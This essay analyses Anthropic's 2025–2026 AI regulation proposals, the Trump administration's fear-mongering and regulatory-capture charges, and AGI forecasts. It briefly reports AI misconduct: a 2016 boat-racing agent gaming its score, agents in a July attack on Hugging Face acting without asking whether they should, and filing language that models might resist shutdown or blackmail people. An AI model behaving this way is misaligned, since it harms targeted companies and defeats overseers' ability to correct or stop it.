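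The blocking power proposed in June had covered deployment. Extending it to training and internal use follows from the danger Amodei now had in mind, that AI could build its own successors. A company can use a new model to write code and design experiments for months before selling it. Much of the risk would arise during those months, before an inspector who examines only finished products would see the model.

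Amodei described recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Companies have used AI for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, which he considered unremarkable. At the other extreme, which he called "full RSI", a model builds its successor without human intervention and the successor does the same. He said AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. The main stated reason for the request is that the danger is near, although the evidence of faster progress supports it.

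The fifth principle is the least specified. Amodei would let a qualified agency set the capability levels, gave no values himself, and preferred such levels to a cap on computing power, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would cap the compute companies spend on AI research. An inspector can measure compute with some confidence, but whether safety has improved enough to match a model's abilities is a matter of judgment, and developers and officials will probably disagree.

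Amodei's position on state laws had hardened too. In June 2025 he could accept a federal standard that replaced them, but now he wanted federal law to set only a minimum in most areas, citing the urgency of the situation. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

### Sixty days, fourteen days and six weeks

The waiting period is the most concrete of the five ideas. Suppose a company finishes training a much better model on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, its researchers could use that model for safety work immediately, but until the end of April they would have to develop its successor with the older model. People would have two months to study the new model before it was used to develop the next one. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control.

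Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants from Congress. He called it an experiment, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Two groups have estimated what such waits would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same organization's model of how AI accelerates its own development. Their results are therefore not independent:

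| Measure | Estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 60 days | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Wait of 14 days | Lifland | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Wait of 14 days | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
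| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because every new generation of models has to wait again. The delay stays modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days adds roughly two days of delay for each extra day. If that rate held for longer waits, companies would have to wait about six months per model for the total delay to reach a year. Amodei's proposal would allow a wait that long because the agency could extend the period, but 60 to 90 days would not be enough by his own standard.

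Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the improvements were unsatisfactory in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and began to require tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models.

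Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is compatible with this, because a company can lose a good part of its lead while the industry reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it otherwise would, especially if the company's researchers keep working in the meantime.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original starting date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors, in its listing documents of 26 October, about a delay of "more than a month". That disclosure makes the delay more believable because, as the post acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also shows that the November announcement was less new than the headlines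 suggested. The post's stronger criticism is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions if they had enough access, but Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

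### Who would decide, and would China catch up?

The proposed law would give officials a great deal of power over a few companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complained that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The complaint is not quite fair, because Amodei wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and in June he had asked for protection against political favouritism. But he had not drafted procedures to achieve these aims. Lifland doubted that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so young, but he still preferred government decisions to letting companies judge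 their own products.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, worried that the rules would be too weak. The major developers already test their models and let third parties test them, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubted that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't manipulate. The power to block training would be one such consequence, but officials could use it only if the tests and reports revealed the danger.

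The best-known argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too. In response, Amodei proposed combining the slowdown with tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, and he supported three bills for this purpose, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. This fits his 2025 idea of using part of an American lead to work on safety.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports him to some extent. It estimates that about seven months of Chinese companies' progress comes from American models, methods and secrets, so when American progress slows, they have less to copy and slow down as well. ChinaTalk concluded that limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all. The estimate involves several uncertain steps, and a lead of six or seven months leaves little room for error if the aim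 is to gain a year or two.

Lifland therefore thought that domestic rules could not reduce the risk enough. He believed that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

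Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believed companies could build AI safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. The argument about authoritarian states is an argument against a unilateral pause, and it is much weaker if China pauses too. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not explain why he was confident about safety, or how Anthropic would notice if he was wrong.

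## Was the forecast fear-mongering, as administration officials said?

Mowshowitz thought Amodei asked for too little, given the danger Amodei described. The Trump administration complained instead that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. From May 2025 on, White House AI advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan made this complaint in several forms, only some of which concerned the forecast date.

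### What did Sacks and Krishnan say?

Sacks already suspected Anthropic of having an agenda in May 2025, when he discussed the company on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He granted that people could reasonably worry about job losses or about an AI that escapes human control. But he said these concerns were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", in a passage quoted by Freedom Bunker. He thought Anthropic had a pattern of taking a legitimate concern and making headlines with the most sensational version of it. One of his examples was Amodei's warning about jobs, which he loosely described as a claim about 50 percent of white-collar jobs. Amodei had said half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs.

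In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap. On 9 August Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post in full with approval. Sacks said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, five American companies had similar models and kept overtaking one another. He also wrote that AI models could not set their own goals and needed people to prompt them and check their work, so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic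 so this could change".

After GPT-5's release, Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He did not name Anthropic or a year, but his attack addressed timing more directly than any of the others.

Sacks made his best-known attack on 14 October, in reply to a post by Jack Clark about a new essay. Besides the line about fear-mongering and regulatory capture, he called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The next month he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

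By September 2026 Sacks was writing mostly about commercial motives. When Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead" without waiting for Washington and to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that their companies faced lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers wanted predictable models anyway. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

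To call the forecast fear-mongering can mean that it was false, that Anthropic did not believe it, or that it did harm. The attacks differ in which of these they allege:

| When | Attack | About the date? | Main charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sacks: concerns hyped beyond the evidence | Partly | False, insincere |
| August 2025 | Sacks: no rapid take-off, AGI overhyped | Indirectly | False |
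| August 2025 | Krishnan: imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | Yes | False, harmful |
| October 2025 | Sacks: fear-mongering to win regulation | No | Insincere, harmful |
| November 2025 | Sacks: a "Doomer Industrial Complex" | No | Harmful |
| January 2026 | Sacks: pessimism could lose the race | No | Harmful |
| September 2026 | Sacks: the motive is partly commercial | No | Insincere |
| September 2026 | Trump: fear of AI is a "hoax" | No | False |

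Someone could agree with every word of Sacks's October post and still expect powerful AI in 2027.

### What was in Clark's essay?

The essay that provoked Sacks, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley. In it, Clark compared humanity to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light today find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

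The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go. For ten years Clark had watched more computation produce new abilities, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He wrote that AI companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year and would spend hundreds of billions the next. He counted himself among the technology optimists, who think AGI "might arrive soon", but he gave no year for it.

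Clark was afraid because developers don't fully understand the systems they train, and those systems can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. His example was from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game for points. It steered its boat in circles, repeatedly hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful could go wrong in the same way. He also wrote that AI was beginning to contribute to its own successors, though self-improving AI did not exist yet.

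His requests were mild. He wanted AI developers to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He also said that people worried about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and that people worried about misaligned AI should force companies like his to publish details about it. He did not ask for licences, a pause or a new agency.

To a suspicious reader, some of Clark's remarks, taken together, could still pass for a plan to frighten the public into accepting regulation. He wrote that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that he wanted to tell far more people what worried him. In context, he wanted disclosure rules in place before the crisis and the public's own concerns to shape policy. His imagery is harder to defend. Anthropic's tests had found that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5,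 showed more signs of recognizing its own situation. Clark compared this to the pile of clothes starting to move and wrote that he was "sure it is coming to life", which is far more than the tests could establish. That claim also fits poorly with a preamble, added after the talk, in which he said his argument did not depend on whether AI is truly self-aware.

### How did Anthropic reply?

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now would help avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he believed had been imposed on nuclear power. His argument was a good answer to the claim that warnings harm the industry,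 because an accident that nobody had prepared for could harm it more.

Amodei's reply came on 21 October. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, did not name Sacks or mention fear-mongering. He complained of "inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" and listed the ways in which the company was working with the government:

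- The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million.
- Federal agencies could have Claude for $1, and it was also running on classified networks.
- Amodei had talked with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, and Anthropic had praised the AI Action Plan.
- The company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats and had former Trump officials on its advisory council.

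He described the fight over state AI laws as a disagreement about "a single proposed amendment" and denied wanting to hurt start-ups. In response to claims that Claude was politically biased, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most rivals.

Amodei began and ended by citing Vice President JD Vance, who had recently said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the aim should be as much of the good and as little of the bad as possible. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Citing Vance was clever because Anthropic was not being disloyal by saying that AI would do some harm if the vice president could say so too. But Vance's remark is so general that Sacks could also have agreed with it.

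Amodei's October statement defended Anthropic's politics but not its forecast. He mentioned "powerful AI technology" without saying when he expected it, and came closest to the forecast when he said that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The omission was probably tactical, since the company had not dropped the prediction. At the end of August, Clark had written on X that progress was on track for a system that could be built at the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027, although there were many reasons it might not happen. In December, Chhabra told senators that powerful AI would be built under Trump.

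### Was the forecast false?

Nobody could have proved the forecast wrong in August 2025, because its earliest date was still more than a year away. GPT-5 could at most have shown that progress was too slow to reach powerful AI in time. If Krishnan meant that AGI would not arrive within a few months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for that, but Anthropic had not predicted that AGI would arrive that soon.

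GPT-5 was also weaker evidence of a slowdown than its reception suggested. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that it was a refinement and not a much larger model, so there was little reason to expect a leap. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend. Such trends call for some caution, because scores on automated tests may overstate how useful the models are. The same issue of Transformer reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without tidying it up.

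Sacks's argument was better than Krishnan's, but it addressed a different claim, that one company's model would take off and leave the rest behind. If five companies have similar models, that hasn't happened. Anthropic's forecast doesn't require a take-off, though. Several companies could reach the level of a Nobel Prize winner within weeks of one another, and in January 2025 Amodei had expected several American companies to have enough chips. By September 2026 Sacks himself saw much less of the competition that had reassured him in August 2025. He told Amodei and Altman that their companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by any reasonable measure. A duopoly is still not a single dominant model, and he had warned that the situation could change.

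The better test is to compare the AI of late 2026 with the four properties in Anthropic's letter to OSTP.

Amodei did not claim that models had reached Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics, but he still put powerful AI a year or two away. In August he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*. He said Anthropic was expanding its work in medicine but offered no clinical results or verified discoveries, as Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* observed.

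The letter describes a system that can use every digital interface and work independently for long periods. The July attack on Hugging Face is evidence of progress toward such a system. The New Indian Express, citing METR's investigation, wrote that OpenAI's agents even sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. The attack is hard to reconcile with Sacks's picture of models that do little unless someone prompts them at every step. But the system in the letter also asks for clarification when it needs to, as an employee would, and these agents didn't ask whether they should attack another company.

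The letter doesn't specify how well a model must control physical equipment. A laboratory might satisfy the criterion by connecting a model to one robot arm, so meeting it would be weak evidence that powerful AI has arrived.

By December 2026, powerful AI as Anthropic defined it had not arrived, but the forecast had not yet failed. The web post's version, which predicted late 2026 or early 2027, was the closest to failing. Anthropic had just postponed pretraining for its next model until January at the earliest, so that model would probably come too late. For the web post's version to come true, powerful AI would then have to come from another company or from further training of an existing model.

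Independent forecasters disagreed widely when the dispute began. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, wrote in The New York Times after GPT-5 that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". His own estimate was 8 to 15 years, or roughly 2033 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought drastic change was hard to rule out within three years and likely enough within ten to justify strong action. These estimates date from 2025 and concern AGI, which people define in different ways. They suggest that 2027 was too early as a single best guess. They support Krishnan much less, because even Marcus's range would put AGI within the working lives of most officials then in office.

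Amodei's record also suggests that he tends to be early. In March 2025, a few days after the letter to OSTP, he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic, which uses AI for programming more heavily than almost anyone, said in mid-2026 that AI wrote about 80 percent of its code. He was right that the share would rise, but it was still below 90 percent there at least 15 months after his prediction. An error of the same proportion would move powerful AI from early 2027 to late 2029. One missed prediction is weak evidence for adjusting the forecast, but the outside forecasts also favor a later date.

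The administration has been somewhat inconsistent too. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. Those statements make sense only if AI is about to become extremely powerful. An official who believes this can still doubt that AI will escape human control, but can't easily dismiss Anthropic's expectations about its power as a hoax.

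### Did Anthropic believe it?

Anthropic also warned investors about its technology, though it would have had good reason to reassure them if it had invented the danger to frighten officials. In the S-1, the listing document it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also wrote that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that if AI helps to build its successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

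The risk section of Anthropic's filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28 percent. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15 percent, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. However, the length proves little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a company that has warned its shareholders is harder to sue.

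The tone is a better guide, and Anthropic's tone with investors differed from Amodei's with the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated AI alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He concluded that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". In September Amodei had warned the public that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. In the passages of the filing that the Associated Press quotes, Anthropic wrote that systems "could" act harmfully at scale, but gave no date. Lawyers' caution may explain much of this. Still, Anthropic gave the public a more alarming version than it gave prospective shareholders, which is some support for what Sacks said in May 2025.

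The spending plans in the S-1 are stronger evidence that Anthropic expects rapid progress. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of developing the next AI, and Anthropic told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. According to a Wall Street Journal report he quotes, it has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, more than its $35 billion in revenue for the twelve months to September 2026. A company that privately expected progress to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But they don't prove that Anthropic expects Nobel-level AI in 2027, because fast growth in ordinary software sales could also pay for them.

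The forecast was good advertising for Anthropic, even with a warning attached, because it predicted that the company's product would soon rival Nobel Prize winners. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that readers should look at interests first, and notes that the share offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and made its insiders billions. Investors had other reasons to pay a high price, though. By Amodei's account, annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The company's reputation for caution has also helped it recruit, as Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another.

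Anthropic's outspokenness has also hurt the company. The Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic's S-1 listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and decisions on employees' visas as possible consequences of its public positions. Amodei claimed in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly accepted this, writing that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

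Sacks's commercial explanation of September 2026 helps Anthropic against the charge of fear-mongering, because a company worries about being sued over a devastating cyberattack only if it thinks its models could enable one. He also proposed a test of the companies' sincerity. If they slowed down on their own, they would earn goodwill, and if they didn't, everyone would know that the talk of slowing was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop". Anthropic's six-week delay passes that test in a small way, but it did not win Sacks over. He responded to Amodei's November essay by attacking the gap between Amodei's "high-minded words" and what his lobbyists were doing.

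Evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger dates back to 2016, when Amodei and Clark wrote about the burning boat, years before they had a company or a product to promote. There is also good evidence that they believe in the date, since Amodei gave roughly the same years in long interviews and Clark repeated them on X. Only their certainty varied, and the firmest wording appeared in short texts for officials and the press. That looks more like ordinary advocacy than deception, since advocates state their beliefs most firmly where doing so is most useful. Still, it left some officials with a firmer forecast than Amodei himself would defend.

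### Did the warnings turn people against AI?

Krishnan and Sacks both said such talk did harm, and investors made the same complaint. One of them, Gavin Baker, said on All-In and on X in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings had contributed to the American backlash against AI, especially data centers. He thought the future head of one of the world's most important companies should be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which carried a TechCrunch story.

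Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He said that his writing was about equally balanced between risks and benefits, and that he had written *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought the industry's picture of the future was not inspiring enough. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers*. He traced this distrust back decades and thought advertising would not fix it, but "actually curing cancer" might.

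Several surveys are relevant to the disagreement, with figures from Diario TI, Common Dreams and The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, reported August 2026 | Americans | More than half are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021 |
| Pew, June 2026 | 5,119 adults | About 60 percent have little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly; 67 percent say the same of the government's ability to regulate it |
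| YouGov for Anthropic, late 2025 | 51,993 people | 15 percent trust AI companies to decide how AI develops; 64 percent worry about job losses |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026 | Ages 18 to 34 | More than 75 percent distrust Amodei; about 70 percent distrust Altman and Mark Zuckerberg |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Americans | More than 60 percent oppose AI facilities in their area |

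The rise in concern since 2021 doesn't show who is right, because most of that period came before Anthropic's letter, and over the same years millions of people began using chatbots and hearing about AI from many other sources. The answers to Pew's question about government fit Amodei's explanation better, because people who doubt both the companies and their regulators seem to distrust institutions in general.

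In August, Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published a manifesto against developers who think AI will eliminate most jobs, and promised a "personal superintelligence for everyone". If gloomy warnings were the main reason for distrust, young people should trust him far more than Amodei, but the gap is only about five points. The comparison is imperfect because Zuckerberg's reputation has suffered for other reasons, including Meta's fines over harm to children, but it suggests that optimism alone would not have prevented distrust of Amodei.

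Baker's case is strongest on jobs. Job loss was the most common worry in the YouGov survey, which began about six months after Amodei's interview with Axios. Amodei's warning was so widely reported that he can hardly claim it had no effect. But TechRadar points out that AI executives had also been selling the technology to other companies as a way to cut labour costs. Workers who heard that pitch would not have needed Amodei's warning to fear for their jobs.

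*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) makes a narrower point. Airlines found that a company does worse by voicing a fear about itself than by saying nothing, because people then associate it with the danger. This may well be true of Anthropic, and would explain the extra five points of distrust. But this is marketing advice, and a company that followed it would also keep quiet about real dangers. Whether a frightening statement does more harm than good depends largely on whether it is true. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the public will be better prepared for having worried early, and Sacks's reassurances of August 2025 will have done more harm than Anthropic's warnings. If it doesn't arrive until 2040, Anthropic will have caused a lot of needless anxiety.

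Sacks's claim that pessimism could lose the race with China is the hardest to test. Public hostility could most plausibly slow American AI through opposition to data centers, which companies need to train models. But the local campaigns that Common Dreams describes are mainly about electricity bills, water use and the small number of permanent jobs. Residents would have these objections even if Amodei had never mentioned 2027. Anthropic itself has a lot to lose if the campaigns succeed, and it warned investors in its S-1 that organized resistance to data centers could make computing power harder to get.

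## Do Anthropic's proposals bear out the charge of regulatory capture?

In his October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. He could be right about the regulation even if Anthropic meant every warning, because that depends on what the rules would do. By late 2026, the rules to examine included a California law, the measures in Amodei's essays, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written.

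### How can one recognize capture?

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in his 1971 paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold back the makers of a substitute product, which companies can't do for themselves. Companies lobby hard for such favours because each gains a lot, while each customer loses too little to fight back.

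Bruce Yandle, another American economist, added in the 1980s that such rules often have two groups of supporters. His example was laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops were shut. Sacks in effect called Anthropic a bootlegger posing as a Baptist, but a company can support a rule on moral grounds and also profit from it.

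Reason, a libertarian magazine, gave a similar economic warning about calls for AI regulation that will "foreclose market entry" and protect established companies' profits. Taken together, these accounts suggest asking who pays, who is exempt, who writes and enforces the rules, and whether they shut rivals out. For Anthropic's main proposals, the answers are roughly these:

| Proposal | Who pays? | Who is exempt? | Who writes and checks? | Are rivals shut out? |
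|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Companies with revenue under $500 million | State legislators, with an exemption Anthropic helped to shape | No |
| Chip controls | Nvidia and Chinese developers | American developers | Federal officials | Chinese ones, on purpose |
| Mandatory testing | Frontier developers | Smaller developers | Evaluators whom the developers may pay, under a bill Anthropic drafted | Only if a rival can't pass or can't afford the tests |
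| Testing of open-weight models | Developers of very capable open models | Less capable models from start-ups and universities | Not settled | Possibly, because open models are harder to make safe |

### What would a start-up owe?

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish the safety protocols for their frontier models. Amodei says that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. So Anthropic influenced the law, as Stigler would have predicted, but used that influence to exempt smaller companies.

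The exemption matters because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a company of any size. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules require staff and outside tests costing $20 million a year. A frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with $50 million would spend 40 percent, which would probably ruin it. Without an exemption, applying the same rules to both could do a lot to protect the larger company from competition.

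Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 has a similar exemption. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that a company falls under the framework only if it trains very large models and also passes one of two financial thresholds: $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The start-up would therefore owe nothing, unless investors had given it an enormous research budget. Under the draft bill based on the framework, the $10 billion developer would have to:

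- test its models for serious risks and publish a safety plan;
- publish a report on each new model;
- protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department;
- let registered outside evaluators review the company and its models regularly.

A federal judge could also suspend the start-up's models. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million in its fourth year of growth, and $20 million would then be at most 4 percent of revenue.

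Anthropic's own history suggests that the SB 53 threshold does little to protect incumbents. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which puts 2024 at about $380 million. Anthropic would have been exempt based on its 2024 revenue, although its models were already among the best in the world, so the law is hardly a barrier to the next such company. The exemption does leave a safety gap, which the research-spending test in the 2026 framework partly closes because a frontier developer spends heavily before it earns much.

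SB 53 does give Anthropic a smaller advantage over its large rivals. Anthropic had already published a safety policy voluntarily, so the law added little work for it. Any competitor that had published less had more to do, though publishing a document is a small burden for OpenAI and Google.

The Trump administration nevertheless considered SB 53 an example of capture. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* reproduces a draft from November 2025 that called the law "complex and burdensome" and blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The order would have created a task force to challenge such laws in court. Transformer noticed that one of the draft's legal arguments closely resembled one that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. If industry authorship is a sign of capture, there was also evidence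 of capture in the campaign against state laws.

### Who gains from chip controls?

Chip controls shut rivals out more completely than any other measure Anthropic supports, because they are designed to. Nvidia loses sales, and Chinese developers' research slows. Anthropic may also gain as a buyer, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to someone else. Anthropic told investors that it competes for computing power with companies that have far more money, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

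Wilcox treats the company's support for the controls as part of a plan to rig the industry's rules. But OpenAI, Google and any American start-up also benefit from the controls, so they don't protect Anthropic from the companies that take most of its potential customers. The controls fit Stigler's theory about as well as a tariff does, because they benefit the whole domestic industry, and they may or may not be worthwhile.

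Anthropic has also lost revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that no other frontier company did this and that it cost "significant short-term revenue", but he gave no figure. The restriction also protects Anthropic, because it makes it harder for those companies to train their own models on Claude's answers.

### Open-weight models and the start-ups that use them

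In his October 2025 statement, Amodei answered the claim that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups by pointing out that they were among its most important customers. Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of them, he wrote, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, although even loyal customers would like a cheaper supplier. It is a poor answer for start-ups that train their own models, because they compete with Anthropic.

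Start-ups made that last point themselves in July 2026. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the association wrote that companies that can't afford frontier prices need access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business.

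Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. More than 270 companies eventually signed it. OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not. The signatories argued that restrictions would push development abroad and concentrate AI in the hands of a few providers. This is a milder form of Sacks's charge, since rules could have this effect whatever their supporters intended. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because companies that run their own open-weight models need chips.

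Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt, according to Quartz (2026).

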